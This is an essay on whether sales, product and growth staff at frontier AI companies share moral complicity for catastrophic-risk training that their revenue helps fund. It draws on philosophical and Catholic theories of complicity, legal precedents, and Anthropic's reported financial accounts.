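# Complicity of product, growth and sales staff in frontier AI training paid for by revenue

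## Who commercial staff are and how they might add to AI risk

An account executive at Anthropic sells banks access to Claude, the company's family of AI models, but does not train the models. Anthropic's job posting *Strategic Account Executive, Retail & Commercial Banking* lists duties that range from finding a likely bank to closing the contract. The account executive looks for ways the bank could use Claude, such as answering customers, processing loan applications or detecting fraud, and wins over its business managers, risk officers and purchasing staff.

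The bank's money may still help to train one. Anthropic is a frontier AI company, meaning it trains the most capable general AI models, as do OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developing such models costs billions of dollars a year, which the companies pay for with revenue from customers and money from investors. Some people think that future models could cause a catastrophe and that the companies are building them too fast. If they are right, the people who bring in the money may share responsibility for the danger with the people who build the models. This kind of responsibility is called complicity, which means moral responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that others carry out.

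### Commercial staff and capabilities staff

Commercial staff are the employees in product, growth, marketing and sales who bring in users and revenue and do not train models. Product managers decide what a product should do and which features the engineers build. Some specialise in growth. Anthropic's *Product Manager, Claude Code Growth*, a job posting for a tool that writes software, lists as its aims acquisition (getting new users), monetization (getting them to pay), retention (keeping them) and "virality" (getting them to bring in others). Growth engineers handle the technical side. Anthropic recruits them to run A/B tests, in which two groups of users see different versions of a page and the company keeps whichever works better. These tests cover, for example, a new user's first steps or the point at which a free user decides whether to subscribe.

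Marketers make the products known and persuade people to try them. At OpenAI they belong to a "Go To Market" team along with sales and support staff. OpenAI's *Account Director, Strategic Banking* says the team's purpose is to bring AI "to as many users as possible". The account director in that posting is OpenAI's counterpart to the Anthropic salesperson, and has targets for both revenue and consumption, meaning how much the customer uses the models. Many business customers pay by use, so a bank that signs a contract but barely uses the product brings in little revenue. Both companies tie part of a salesperson's pay to results. OpenAI offers commission, and a later copy of Anthropic's banking posting says its range of $290,000 to $435,000 a year includes target commissions or bonuses.

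Customer-facing engineers make sure that customers use the models. OpenAI's *AI Deployment Engineer* describes an engineer who helps customers after the sale to choose projects and take them from prototype to daily operation. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* describes one who builds the systems alongside the customer's staff and spends up to half their time travelling.

Capabilities staff are the researchers and engineers whose work makes models more capable. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* posting describes one such job and includes no revenue target. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The engineer tries out new model designs and learning methods, prepares data, runs experiments, and gets training jobs to work across thousands of chips.

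Some jobs fall between the two groups. OpenAI expects the forward deployed engineer to produce feedback that "changes product and model roadmaps", so this engineer may have some influence over what the next model is good at. Someone whose feedback steers the training of models is doing a little capabilities work, whatever their job title. The Anthropic account executive also passes customers' wishes back to the company, but to shape products, security requirements and marketing.

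### Why today's sales pay for models that do not exist yet

A company makes a model by training it. Software feeds a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the network predicts that data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. The company has to pay for this training before the model has any customers. It then runs the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Each time someone asks a question of a bank's chatbot that runs on Claude, for example, Anthropic pays a small amount for inference.

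Most of that bill pays for experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and models that the company never releases, rather than for the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up about 10% of what OpenAI spent in 2024 on computing power for developing new models. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%. These estimates are rough and depend on assumptions about chip prices and how efficiently the chips ran, and leaving out one family of models would roughly halve MiniMax's share. In all three cases, though, the rest of the research cost several times as much as the final runs. Saying that the account executive's sales pay for "the next training run" is therefore a simplification. They go towards ongoing research,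 and nobody could match a given contract to a given run.

Companies also pay for a model's development several months before they release it, as Denain and Wu point out. By the time a bank can buy a model, its maker has already paid for most of the work, so the bank's payments come too late to fund it. They go first to inference and the other costs of serving the bank, and whatever remains can go towards models still in development. For Anthropic in 2025, figures that Epoch AI, a research institute, took from press reports imply that inference used about 60% of revenue and that training cost more than twice what was left, so investors had to make up the difference.

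That balance can change quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before offering shares to the public, reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. The company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. With that much money, one more contract with a bank may not matter much.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, thinks that sales as a whole matter a great deal. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), she writes that better models attract more users and that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". This cycle, in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more compute, which trains better models, is the compute feedback loop. Sales can have an effect even before the company spends the money, because, Friar explains, OpenAI has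 to commit to computing capacity years ahead and releases capital in stages as it sees signs of real demand. Habitual use also makes revenue easier to predict, which supports long-term investment. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar counts business customers' commitments among the evidence on which the company bases its investments, though she adds that private capital and commercial partnerships also support its growth. So a bank that signs a long contract may help OpenAI justify a data centre that will not open for years. However, this is a finance chief's public account of a whole company, and it does not show how much difference a single salesperson makes.

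In the short run, customers can even slow training, because serving them also takes compute. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of heaviest customer use, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A rush of new users might therefore delay an experiment this week, even if revenue from them might pay for more chips next year.

Companies and journalists often give revenue as a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. If a company takes in $1 billion in a month, its run rate is $12 billion, even if it earned far less than that over the past year. Anthropic reported a run rate above $65 billion in July 2026, but its revenue for the whole second quarter was only a little more than $11.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Four quarters like that would come to about $46 billion. The distinction matters for the account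 executive's case because a company cannot buy chips with a run rate, although it can use one to persuade investors to pay for them.

### The harm at issue

The feared harm is a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. It could come from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct. It could also come from misuse, where people deliberately use a capable system to cause mass harm, for instance by developing weapons.

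Many people who worry about them think speed makes both worse, because nobody yet knows how to make very powerful systems safe. This is the main argument against taking such jobs in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours argues that the great majority of jobs at these companies speed up progress towards very powerful systems, which leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks. Researchers and engineers do this directly, while others do it indirectly by promoting products, attracting investors or just making the company more successful. The guide therefore lists sales, marketing and product jobs among those to avoid unless one has great trust in the company.

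Complicity also requires a principal wrong, which is a wrongful act by someone else to which the accomplice contributes. Here, that would be training dangerous models too fast or without enough safety precautions. A company could commit this wrong without causing a catastrophe, much as a drunk driver does wrong even if nobody is hurt. But if the danger is negligible or the company's precautions are good enough, there is no principal wrong for commercial staff to be complicit in.

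People disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe is. When 80,000 Hours revised its guide in August 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and to some extent Google DeepMind had expressed concern about catastrophic risks, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was a prominent sceptic.

Not everyone who takes the danger seriously thinks that going faster is bad. If work on models slows down while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, developers could later use all those chips at once and make a sudden leap. Researchers would then have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. OpenAI has argued that releasing commercial products along the way gives society a chance to adapt. Another argument is that a careful company with the best models can do safety research on them, set standards that rivals copy, and press governments for sensible rules. It needs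 money to stay at the front, so selling its products might reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours accepts that this could be true of an unusually responsible company. The argument doesn't apply to a salesperson at a careless company, even if they do exactly the same work as one at a responsible company.

### Three routes from a sale to the harm

The simplest way commercial staff might add to AI risk is by bringing in revenue. Customers' payments help a company buy training compute, and more compute lets it build more capable models sooner. This is true even if a bank wants only a customer-service tool, because money is fungible. If the bank's fees cover some of Anthropic's inference costs, the investors' money that would have covered them can go to training instead.

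Lock-in means that users or customers stay with a product because leaving would be too expensive or disruptive. A bank that has rebuilt its loan processing around one company's models cannot easily stop using them. Once many customers are locked in, withdrawing a dangerous model or pausing development would hurt many people who had no part in creating the danger, so managers and governments might hesitate to do either.

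Deployment pressure is pressure from revenue, usage or competition to release a model sooner or with fewer checks. It could do harm even if sales never paid for any extra chips. If an account executive has promised a bank a new model by March, or a growth manager warns that users are leaving for a rival, the company's leaders have a reason to cut safety tests short. But some customers, such as a bank with strict regulators, may insist on more testing.

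### Contribution, wrongness and blame

Arguments about commercial staff often mix up separate questions. One is the factual question of whether these employees add to the danger. The answer depends on where the money they bring in goes, how much dependence or pressure their work creates, and what would have happened without them. Another salesperson might have closed the same deal. 80,000 Hours doubts that this excuses much, since the person who gets a job is probably better at it than the runner-up. Even so, if an account executive's contribution is measured against what the runner-up would have sold, it is only the difference between their sales, which could be far smaller than the value of the contracts.

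Contributing to a danger is not always wrong. Few people would object to an electrician wiring a data centre, though that contributes too. Whether the account executive does wrong depends on whether the company does, how closely selling is connected to the company's wrongdoing, and what other effects the sale has. Someone who sells for the most careful company may believe that every bank they win as a customer from a rival makes the world a little safer. If they are right, the sale might be justified even though it speeds up training.

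Two people who do the same wrong can deserve very different amounts of blame, depending on what they knew, how much control they had, and what they would have lost by refusing. A new recruit who has never heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe might bring in as much revenue as a head of sales who believes it and raises the targets anyway, but it would be odd to blame them equally. An account executive who knowingly sets out to fund reckless training and then loses the deal has contributed no revenue to it, but may still be to blame for trying.

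## Philosophical theories of complicity and what they say about raising money

Suppose that an AI company does wrong by training its models too fast, and one of its account executives has sold a bank a contract worth $5 million a year. The account executive knows the arguments about catastrophic risk and doubts that the company is careful enough. Philosophers disagree about what would make this person an accomplice. Some say the sale has to help bring the training about, while others say it is enough that the account executive intentionally takes part in what the company does. Catholic moral theologians first ask what the account executive intends, and then whether this person has a good enough reason to keep selling.

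### Helping someone else do wrong

Lawyers call the person who commits a wrong the principal. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but an accomplice does so through the principal. Someone who pays a hitman causes the victim's death, but only the hitman has killed anyone. Many acts, including killing, torturing and enslaving, can't be performed by getting someone else to do them, and training a model seems to be another. An account executive who brings in money for training has not trained anything, so they can be at most an accomplice.

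Gardner holds that an accomplice must also have had some effect. Someone who tries to help a wrongdoer but has no effect has only attempted to be complicit, although the attempt may also be wrong. But the help need not be necessary. In Gardner's example, a burglar uses borrowed tools but could have got in without them, and the lender still contributed to the break-in. Similarly, the account executive can't avoid complicity by showing that the company would have trained the model without this bank. They would have to show that the bank's business contributed nothing to the training, perhaps because serving the bank cost more than it paid.

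They might say instead that a colleague would have closed the deal. Gardner calls "if I don't do it, somebody else will" the "arms dealer" defence. A dealer has to justify his own deals, even though there may well be just as many arms deals in the world if he retired. He can point to the deals he displaced only if he went into the business in order to displace them, and arms dealers who use the defence clearly didn't.

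This has an odd consequence for AI sales. Suppose two account executives at a careful company each win a bank's business from a careless rival. One took the job to keep revenue from the rival, while the other took it for the pay and never thought about rivals. The effects are identical, but only the first can use the rival's lost revenue as a justification. The first must also show that the rival's training would have been bad enough to justify helping with their own company's. If they can, Gardner would probably not call them an accomplice, because he thinks at least some questions of justification have to be settled before anyone applies that label.

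Kutz, a philosopher of law, thinks Gardner's requirement is too strict. In many cases nobody can tell whether help had an effect, and Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless complicity* that it is enough if the help might have had one. One of his examples is money that a criminal will need only if the scheme costs more than expected. The disagreement matters for a company with as much cash as Anthropic, because the bank's payments might sit in an account for years. Gardner would have to wait to see whether they contributed to training, but Kutz could count them as aid while they are still in reserve.

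Defenders of the causal view can reply with a weaker test of causation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses one on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the company has $3 billion available for it. The company could pay for the run without the bank's $5 million. But that $5 million and $995 million of the company's other money are together just enough to pay for the run, and without the $5 million that set would fall short. By this test the contract helped to cause the training, and so did every other contract that contributed to the $3 billion. A test this easy to pass can't show how much any one person is to blame, and Porter and colleagues treat being a cause as only a precondition of moral responsibility.

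### How much blame an accomplice deserves

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) is the fullest attempt to measure an accomplice's blame. In a précis of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as "a secondary contribution of a causal (or potentially causal) sort" to someone else's wrong, so on this point they are closer to Kutz than to Gardner.

Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. An accomplice has to act voluntarily, and has to know, or be at fault for not knowing, that the act contributes to what someone else is doing and that what the other person is doing is wrong. The accomplice doesn't have to join in or want the wrong to succeed. In their example, someone who signs a cheque, foreseeing that the recipient will use the money to buy weapons and kill people, is complicit even if they intend nothing beyond the signature. The account executive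 also meets this threshold if the company is doing wrong, since they sell voluntarily, know that revenue helps to pay for training, and have heard the arguments against it. That gives them "a case to answer", which they might be able to answer well.

How much blame remains depends on four factors: how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, writes the relation like this:

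blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness refers to how bad the wrong is, which is separate from how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. If Jim shoots her, he does something worse than Sam does, but Sam deserves more blame because Jim acted under duress. An AI company's chief executive might likewise have an excuse, such as an honest and reasonable belief that racing ahead is the safest course. That belief doesn't excuse an account executive who doesn't share it.

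Responsibility depends on how voluntary the contribution was and on what the person knew or should have known. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless, because the formula multiplies by responsibility, which in this case is zero. An account executive who could be selling another company's software does not have the excuse of coercion.

The contribution factor has six parts, which Lepora and Goodin discuss in turn:

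- Centrality depends on the size of the contribution and on how likely it is to be needed. If the company would need this bank's money in only one out of a thousand equally likely ways of paying for its next run, the contract is not very central. Lepora and Goodin go by what people could expect beforehand, so it doesn't matter if the money later turns out to have been superfluous.
- Proximity falls with the number of chance events and other people's choices still to come. After the bank signs, executives have to set a budget, find chips and approve the run, and researchers have to make it work. The account executive is a long way off.
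- Irreversibility is higher if the act locks in later steps. A five-year commitment that helps the company justify a data centre counts for more than a monthly subscription.
- Temporality concerns when the act takes place. The bank pays for a model after the company has trained it, which might seem to let the account executive off. But rewarding a practice can keep it going, and good sales of this year's model encourage the company to train next year's.
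- Planning role separates people who make the plan from people who follow it. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it purely for pay. Both are complicit, and the account executive is more like the one who works to someone else's specification.
- Responsiveness is how far a person adjusts to what the others are doing so that the plan succeeds. An account executive who times contracts to fit the training budget is more responsive than one who works through a list of banks.

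Shared purpose can also be a matter of degree, but it is hard to apply to AI companies because none of them aims at a catastrophe. A company that does wrong probably does so by accepting too much danger to get a powerful model. Both the account executive and the chief executive can want a powerful model without wanting anybody to be reckless. So shared purpose may add little to anyone's blame, and the account executive's share depends mostly on their small contribution to something that could be extremely bad.

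A serious weakness of the formula is that it multiplies a person's contribution, which is tiny and which nobody can measure, by the badness of the wrong, which is enormous and disputed, so the result could be almost anything. The formula is more useful for comparing people at the same company, because the badness of the wrong is the same for all of them. Someone who brings in ten times as much revenue as a colleague contributes more, whether the chance of catastrophe is 20% or 0.2%.

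*On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a 2013 book review, predicts that some readers will find Lepora and Goodin too liberal in what they allow, or too consequentialist, meaning too ready to judge acts by their results. They hold that being complicit is sometimes the best thing a person can do. The review's example is Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. Lepora and Goodin would reply that they are more honest about the wrong involved than someone who denies doing anything wrong because their intentions are pure. On their view, an account executive who sells for a careful company to reduce the risk may be doing the right thing. If the company's training is still wrong, the executive is also complicit in it, and the good they do has to outweigh that.

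### Taking part in what a group does

Hundreds of Allied planes firebombed Dresden in a single night during the Second World War, killing as many as 25,000 people. The firestorm would have killed just as many if one plane had stayed home, so each crew could say that its own plane made no difference. Kutz holds the crews accountable anyway, as the philosopher Peter Levine explains in his blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*.

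Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) rejects the common assumptions that people answer only for harms they made a difference to and only for harms they could control. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) quotes his alternative principle, under which I am accountable for the wrong others do or the harm they cause if I intentionally participate in what they do, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz reasons that people who act together each intend their own part to contribute to a common result. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, both can say "we had a picnic", and each acts on a shared will. On this view, nobody would need to trace the money or ask whether a colleague would have made the sale.

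Whether sales staff are complicit in training depends on whether selling a product counts as taking part in it. One chapter of Kutz's *Complicity* begins with a bank robbery, according to *Kutz (2000) Complicity (3) Acting Together* (Soyo_Kim, 2025). The getaway driver knows about a robbery but not that the target is a bank, and a gun dealer has sold the robbers a shotgun without checking the buyer's police record. Kutz asks which of them belongs to the "they" who robbed the bank. The driver has at least joined a robbery, whereas the dealer has only supplied one. An account executive looks more like the driver, because they have joined the company and work to its plan, even if they know nothing about the next model. The customer is an outsider, like the dealer.

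Kutz also discusses employees who say their own part is harmless, and Pauer-Studer describes two of his cases. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz considers the engineer complicit because of the engineer's constant interaction with the company, whatever the engineer thinks of its aims. Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz argues that her work there makes no sense apart from the larger project.

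The account executive has a better excuse than either of them. Unlike the engineer, whose modules end up in the mines, the account executive makes nothing that ends up in a model. If the company stopped training tomorrow, it could keep selling its finished models for a while, so the job makes sense without the next training run. But a frontier AI company plans to keep training through the compute feedback loop, and selling is one stage of that loop. An account executive who wins a bank's business by promising it better models next year makes future training part of the offer. "I only sell" is therefore a weak defence on Kutz's view, though it is stronger for someone who sells an old product that needs no new models.

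Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz argues that people like Miriam can't sustain such a narrow picture of their own work, but some people deceive themselves easily. Pauer-Studer looks instead at the rules and aims that define a professional role. A basketball player can occasionally break a rule but can't reject the rules and still be a basketball player. Similarly, an account executive can disagree with a release date but can't reject the aim of earning money for the company. Training new models is part of what makes a company a frontier AI company, so it would be hard to describe a sales job there as having nothing to do with training. However, Pauer-Studer's main example is a judge in the SS, and a company that trains models under real safety rules is a very different kind of institution.

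Gardner objects more fundamentally that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making some difference to it, and that Kutz seems to blame people for the company they keep. Part of the answer is that Kutz treats participation only as a threshold. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of the book, Kutz (2000) writes that what a person then owes depends on their position. Levine, who knows Kutz, would not accuse individual Dresden crew members of homicide, but thinks they owe regret and self-scrutiny that somebody at home in Iowa does not. Collins and de Haan similarly argue in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* that members of a group share more of the blame for each other's contributions the more they act on shared intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what is going on. An account executive and a researcher who rarely meet would have little influence on each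 other. The account executive might owe an honest look at what the company is doing, and some effort to change it, without deserving anything like the blame of the people in charge.

### Cooperation with evil

Catholic theologians have long thought about jobs that help other people do wrong. In *The nature of material cooperation and moral complicity*, Barrera (2011) credits the main rule to Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), an Italian moral theologian. Liguori distinguished formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad will, from material cooperation, in which the helper contributes to the bad act without intending it. Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation is permissible if the helper's act is not wrong in itself and the helper has a just reason for it. The more serious the wrong and the more closely the helper assists it, the weightier that reason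 must be.

The same work can be formal or material cooperation, depending on the worker's intention. *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* (Grisez, 1997) describes two police officers who keep anti-abortion activists away from women entering a clinic. George has invested in the clinic and wants the abortions to go ahead. Jane opposes abortion but is afraid of losing her job. If abortion is wrong, as Grisez believes, George cooperates formally and Jane only materially. By the same reasoning, an account executive who wants the company to win the AI race whatever the risk cooperates formally in reckless training, while one who wants to earn a living and would prefer more caution cooperates only materially.

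A person can formally cooperate in a wrong they dislike. Grisez describes Christine, who runs an agency for temporary workers and wants a contract with a firm that expects "hostesses" to provide sex. She hates prostitution but arranges for an escort service to supply them to avoid losing the contract. Grisez calls this formal cooperation because Christine intends the prostitution as a means to her own end. EWTN's *Co-operation In Evil* extends the idea to people who profit directly from someone else's wrongdoing.

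This could implicate an account executive who needs a better model to meet next year's target, because they intend the company to train it as a means to their commission. But if the wrong lies in training too fast, they would have to intend the haste as well to be complicit. Somebody who only hopes for a good new model doesn't intend the haste, but somebody who presses the company to drop a safety test so that the model will be ready for a customer probably does, even if they would prefer that nobody was in a hurry.

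Material cooperation can be proximate or remote. National Catholic Register's *Formal vs. Material* counts delivering telephone books as remote, even if somebody uses one to arrange an abortion, and a nurse's work in an abortion operating room as proximate. Selling to a bank seems remote, because several other people's decisions separate the contract from a training run. The closest of Grisez's cases is Pedro, who buys produce for a grocery chain from growers who mistreat their workers. Pedro intends only to get good produce at a good price, but accepts that his orders help the growers. Grisez doesn't condemn him outright, but warns that his job will make the injustice seem less important to him, and that nobody will take him seriously if he campaigns against it while still buying. An account executive who wanted to warn the public about AI could face both problems.

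Staff also need a good enough reason to stay. In Grisez's view, a man of sixty who can't otherwise support his family has a stronger reason to keep a tainted job than one who could afford to retire. By that standard, pay alone is a poor reason for a well-paid account executive who could sell something else. A real chance of making AI safer by strengthening a careful company would be a much better reason.

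Liguori gave no method for deciding when a reason is weighty enough, and Grisez admits that nobody can add up the goods and harms on a single scale. Grisez relies instead on prudence, meaning that a careful person lists the reasons on both sides and will sometimes see that one side is clearly stronger. That may work for Pedro, who can find out how the growers behave, but it helps less when reasonable people put the chance of disaster anywhere from negligible to very high. Grisez does give the account executive two things to weigh. The number of possible victims counts against cooperating, and doubt about whether the harm will happen counts in favor of it.

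### Does raising money amount to funding training?

A customer who pays for answers from a finished model has not asked the company to train a new one. The usual argument for connecting the payment to the training is that money is fungible, so money given for one purpose frees money for another. The US Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American activists wanted to help two groups that the government had listed as terrorist organisations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, with peaceful work such as petitioning the United Nations. The court ruled six to three that Congress could forbid this. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that help with lawful activities frees other resources for violence and also makes the groups look more legitimate.

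Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He accepted that money is fungible, but could not see how a terrorist group could turn a lesson on petitioning the UN into weapons, or how the lesson would free up money to buy them. He thought the argument about legitimacy had "no natural stopping place", since almost any association with a group might help its reputation. He would have required proof that the activists knew or intended that their help would assist terrorism.

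Training AI models is lawful, so only the justices' reasoning carries over. Revenue is the kind of support Roberts and Breyer agreed about. They disagreed about the kind a marketer gives by making an AI company look respectable without bringing in customers. Breyer's worry seems right in that case, because if improving a company's reputation were enough for complicity, journalists who praised its products would be accomplices too.

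Even revenue is only partly fungible, because some of it covers the cost of serving the customer. Suppose the bank pays $5 million and costs $3 million to serve. The company can spend only the other $2 million on anything else, since it would not have had the $3 million cost without this customer. If it puts half of its spare money into training compute, the contract adds $1 million to training, and the other $1 million goes to things like salaries, safety research and savings. It would therefore be wrong for the account executive to claim to have raised money only for safety research, or for a critic to claim that the whole contract went into training.

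In the Ministries Case (1949), an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Karl Rasche, a director of Dresdner Bank, over the bank's loans to SS businesses that used slave labour, though it convicted him on other counts. The judges compared a lender to a merchant who sells building materials knowing that the owner will use the building unlawfully. They reasoned that lending money, like selling goods, does not make a bank a partner in the borrower's enterprise. They said such a loan "may well be condemned from a moral standpoint" but would not call it a crime.

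Rasche's acquittal is therefore little comfort to someone asking a moral question. He was also an outsider to the borrowers' businesses, which makes him more like an AI company's customer than its account executive, who works for the company that does the training. In the Flick Case (1947), another American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick partly for his donations to the SS, and thought it immaterial whether the SS had spent them on salaries or on lethal gas. The main difference is that Flick gave money to an organisation whose whole character was criminal, while Rasche's bank made commercial loans. An AI company with many harmless customers is not much like the SS, so the Flick Case applies to it less easily than the fungibility of money might suggest.

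### Too many accomplices

If bringing in money makes someone complicit, then paying it seems to make customers complicit too, whether the customer is a bank or a student with a $20 subscription. The same reasoning seems to apply to chip makers, who supply the hardware, and to people with pensions, who may own shares in the company without knowing it. An argument that implicates so many people might be flawed.

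Kutz can exclude most of these people because they haven't joined the company's project, just as motorists haven't joined a project to pollute the air. In *Problematic Accountability*, another chapter of his book, he accepts that his principle does not apply in the usual way to harms like pollution, which come from many separate acts, though it does cover people who work together as employees. But it is strange that a company that supplies the chips for a training run counts as an outsider when it may do far more for the run than any account executive. Investors are difficult too. Levine thinks that someone who chooses to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people is morally involved even if they had no reason to know about the negligence, but it is unclear whether that should extend to a pension saver who never chose the shares.

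On a causal view, the long list of contributors is harder to avoid. Gardner answers that people have limited attention and can usually do more good by watching their own conduct than by policing everyone else's. Investigating every company in a pension fund would be a poor use of a saver's time, but an account executive spends all week working for one company and doesn't have that excuse.

Lepora and Goodin can accept a longer list and assign different degrees of blame to the people on it. Many customers don't know that they are contributing to anything dangerous and could not reasonably have found out, and those who do know contribute very little. At $20 a month, it would take more than 20,000 subscribers to pay as much as the bank in the example, although the account executive shares the credit for that contract with everyone who built and supported the product. Under Lepora and Goodin's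 formula, a chip maker bears a large share of blame if its managers know the risks, which seems better than leaving it out.

Grisez accepts that many people count as accomplices. Grocers cooperate materially with gluttony, letter carriers with pornography, and taxpayers with nuclear weapons, yet he thinks that paying taxes is a duty. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Cooperation with Evil* gives the example of a supplier who knows that a hospital will use the same instruments for both good and immoral operations, and allows that material cooperation is sometimes justified. The list seems absurd only if we assume that every accomplice deserves serious blame. The objection does show that "your work helps to pay for it" is a weak accusation on its own. A critic also has to show that the account executive contributes a good deal, knows it, and lacks a good enough reason for doing the work.

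### Complicity in what?

None of these theories makes the account executive complicit in permissible training, however much money they raise. The executive may still do wrong in other ways, such as by lying to the bank about how safe the product is. Kutz's principle, however, covers harm as well as wrong. If a company took every reasonable precaution and a disaster happened anyway, its staff might owe the victims something, such as regret or help, without having been accomplices to a wrong.

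People can therefore agree about complicity and still reach opposite verdicts on the same job, because they disagree about AI companies. Catholic writers share Liguori's distinctions but disagree about whether there is any evil to cooperate with. Some think that using a chatbot is always evil, according to Catholic Moral Theology's *Are Chatbots Like War?*, while others look for acceptable uses.

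The hardest case is training that is risky but may never hurt anyone. Some risks to other people's lives are wrong to take, like drunk driving, and others are permissible, like ordinary driving. Whether the risk from training is permissible depends on how likely a catastrophe is, what precautions the company takes, what benefits it can reasonably expect, and whether the people at risk have had any say. If the risk is unjustifiable, the company does wrong as soon as it begins training, and the account executive can be complicit even if no one is ever harmed.

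The account executive often won't know whether the risk is justifiable. Lepora and Goodin would not excuse them for failing to look into it when they could and should have. Someone who has looked into it and honestly concluded that the company is careful enough has a much better defence, even if they are wrong. Someone who thinks the company is probably reckless, and keeps selling because nobody can prove it, does not have that defence.

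There might also be no single company to blame, if each trains at a pace that would be safe if it were alone and the danger comes only from several of them racing. Gardner, Lepora and Goodin could still ask whether each company adds to the others' haste, and whether a sale helps it do so. Kutz would find the case harder, because an account executive takes part in their own company's work, but the race as a whole might be more like pollution, which nobody intends and no single organisation carries out.

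## Company accounts: who pays for training

Revenue from customers covered about a ninth of Anthropic's spending in 2024 and nearly all of it in the first nine months of 2026. The charge that commercial staff help fund training is therefore much stronger against someone who sells Claude today than against someone who sold it two years ago. Its strength also varies a great deal between companies.

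A rough way to measure the customers' share is to divide a company's revenue by its operating expenses, which are the costs of running the business, such as computing, salaries and research. If revenue falls short, the gap is the operating loss, which investors have to cover. The net loss that makes headlines is a much worse guide because it can include amounts the company never spent. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, but about $34 billion of it came from a rise in the estimated value of financing that could later turn into shares.

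### Anthropic's bill since 2024

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in the filing for its share offering, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company began selling commercially in 2023 and took in $41 million that year. Revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and then to $4.585 billion in 2025. Dina gives an operating loss of $2.98 billion for 2024 and operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter of 2026, which Rijo (2026) covers in detail in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Where a source gives only revenue and the operating profit or loss, the expenses below are calculated from those two figures.

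| Period | Revenue | Operating expenses | Revenue ÷ expenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $3.37 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.65 billion | 36% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $6.40 billion | 74% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $10.58 billion | 109% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $17.52 billion | 97% |

The ratio for the first half of 2026 is $16.29 billion ÷ $16.98 billion, or 96%, and it is also 96% for the first nine months.

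These percentages probably understate how much of Anthropic's cash spending was covered by revenue. The third-quarter expenses include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, revenue would have covered about 109% of expenses again. The company also paid staff $2.2 billion in shares in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for that half at plus $3.9 billion, although the accounts show an operating loss of $0.7 billion.

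Investors supplied most of their money to Anthropic after customers had begun to cover its costs. Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025 and $131.7 billion six months later. If the business produced $3.9 billion of the increase, nearly all of the other $107 billion presumably came from investors. By then Anthropic had spent little of the money it had raised, so its operating losses for 2024 and 2025, about $11 billion together, are a better measure of what investors had paid for than the total raised.

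Anthropic raised a further $81.3 billion from investors when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company had named infrastructure, operating costs and staff as possible uses for the money, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports.

### How much of the customers' money reached training

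The share of training costs that revenue covered may differ from the 36% of all costs it covered. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for developing models and $2.7 billion on inference, a total of $6.8 billion, which is close to the figure in the filing. Epoch's estimate of all expenses, $9.7 billion, was about $3 billion too low, so its split of the compute bill is more useful than its total.

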